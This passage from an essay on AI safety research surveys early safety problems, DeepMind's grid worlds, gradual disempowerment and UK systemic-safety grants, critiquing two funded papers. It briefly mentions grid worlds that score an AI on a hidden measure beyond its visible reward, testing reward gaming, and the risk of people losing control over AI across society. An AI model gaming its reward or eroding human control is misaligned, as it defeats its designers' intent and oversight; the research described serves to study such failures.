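5. Robustness to new situations: habits it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

For each problem, the paper suggested experiments to run on existing systems. In 2017 researchers at DeepMind turned several of the problems into small grid worlds, where they could see an unsafe method fail within an afternoon. Some of these worlds gave the AI a visible reward but also scored it on a hidden measure of what its designers wanted.

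The paper contributed to this, but it is hard to say how much. OpenAI had opened a few months earlier, funding for safety research was growing, and AI systems were becoming capable enough to fail in ways worth studying. The paper also mentioned fairness, privacy and policy only as related topics, not as part of its five problems, so the effects of AI on institutions remained outside the new field's main agenda.

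Douglas's list of projects on gradual disempowerment is a similar attempt to make a vague subject concrete. Unlike the cleaning robot's problems, which could appear inside a single program, gradual disempowerment would happen across a whole society.

### Funding, workshops and early results

Society-level alignment now has some of the usual features of a research field, including workshops and benchmarks. In July 2025, Kulveit, Duvenaud and others held a workshop in Vancouver on what a good society could look like once AI can do all human work, and a second followed in San Diego that December. The benchmarks include Muses-Bench, for assistants with several principals, and Disempower-Grid, for harm to bystanders.

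Public funding began a little earlier, in May 2024, when the British government announced £8.5 million for "systemic AI safety". *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding* calls this an emerging field concerned with AI's effects on society. The call for proposals, *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants*, asked for exploratory projects and said that larger bids would follow. The UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* reports that more than 300 groups applied and 20 won grants of up to £200,000 each, a total of at most £4 million.

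Research on making individual AI systems behave as intended has more money. The institute's Alignment Project had £27 million by February 2026 and had awarded its first grants to 60 projects, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

Many of the 20 systemic projects are about privacy, security or reliability in a particular industry. One examines how local governments adopt AI, which is close to the bus depot example. Others study AI in courts or train union members to recognize AI's risks. No project title mentions people's ability to correct or replace an AI system.

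One grant supported a study of whether AI can work out where someone took a photo. In *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models. The best one placed 61% of photos like those on social media within a kilometer of the right spot. On ordinary street scenes, it got within 100 kilometers only 11.6% of the time. This is useful evidence of a threat to privacy. The researchers argue that risk depends on social context, but their experiments test only models, not how stalkers or advertisers use them or how people could protect themselves.

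Another grant helped pay for a tool that estimates whether a website is credible. For *CrediBench* (2025), Kondrup, Yang and colleagues combined the text of websites with the links between them and tracked both over time. Their classifier labeled sites as credible or not with 85% accuracy, compared with 56% for the best earlier method they tested.

That result is less impressive because about 650,000 of the 662,575 labeled sites came from lists for detecting phishing, and fewer than 5,000 came from lists of misinformation. In a separate test, a model trained only on the phishing labels scored 76.4%, while one trained only on the misinformation labels scored 47.1%, which is worse than guessing. The 85% therefore mostly measures how well the tool spots fraud. Another test, which used expert ratings of 11,520 news sites, is better evidence. The average error fell from 0.162 to 0.107 on a scale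 from 0 to 1. None of these tests shows whether the tool helps readers make better decisions.

These two papers are a biased sample of the grants, because projects that fail are less likely to publish. All 20 projects would be a much better sample, since the institute chose them before anyone knew the results. Following all of them for several years would teach us more about how often such projects succeed than studying another famous success.

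Other funders and advisory groups usually describe their goal as resilience. The German research ministry funded a project on AI's systemic and existential risks to society, which produced *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists helping institutions recover from disruption as a goal. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes a way to measure resilience, and *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) extends it to companies' contributions. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts as "uneven and largely untested".

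Resilience is easier to agree on than collective human control, but it is a different goal. A planning office could recover from a flood of AI-written letters by deleting them unread, and residents would still lose their say in its decisions.

Parts of the field are at different stages. Indexes of resilience or human influence resemble the social indicators of about 1970, which drew plenty of interest but little agreement on what to measure or how to act on the results. Research on shared assistants is closer to kidney exchange just before the first hospitals joined, because it has precisely defined problems, measures of success and promising simulations. But the economists who designed kidney exchange also had surgeons who wanted to use it. Researchers on shared assistants would need a similar partner, such as a planning office that wants to know which letters it has missed.
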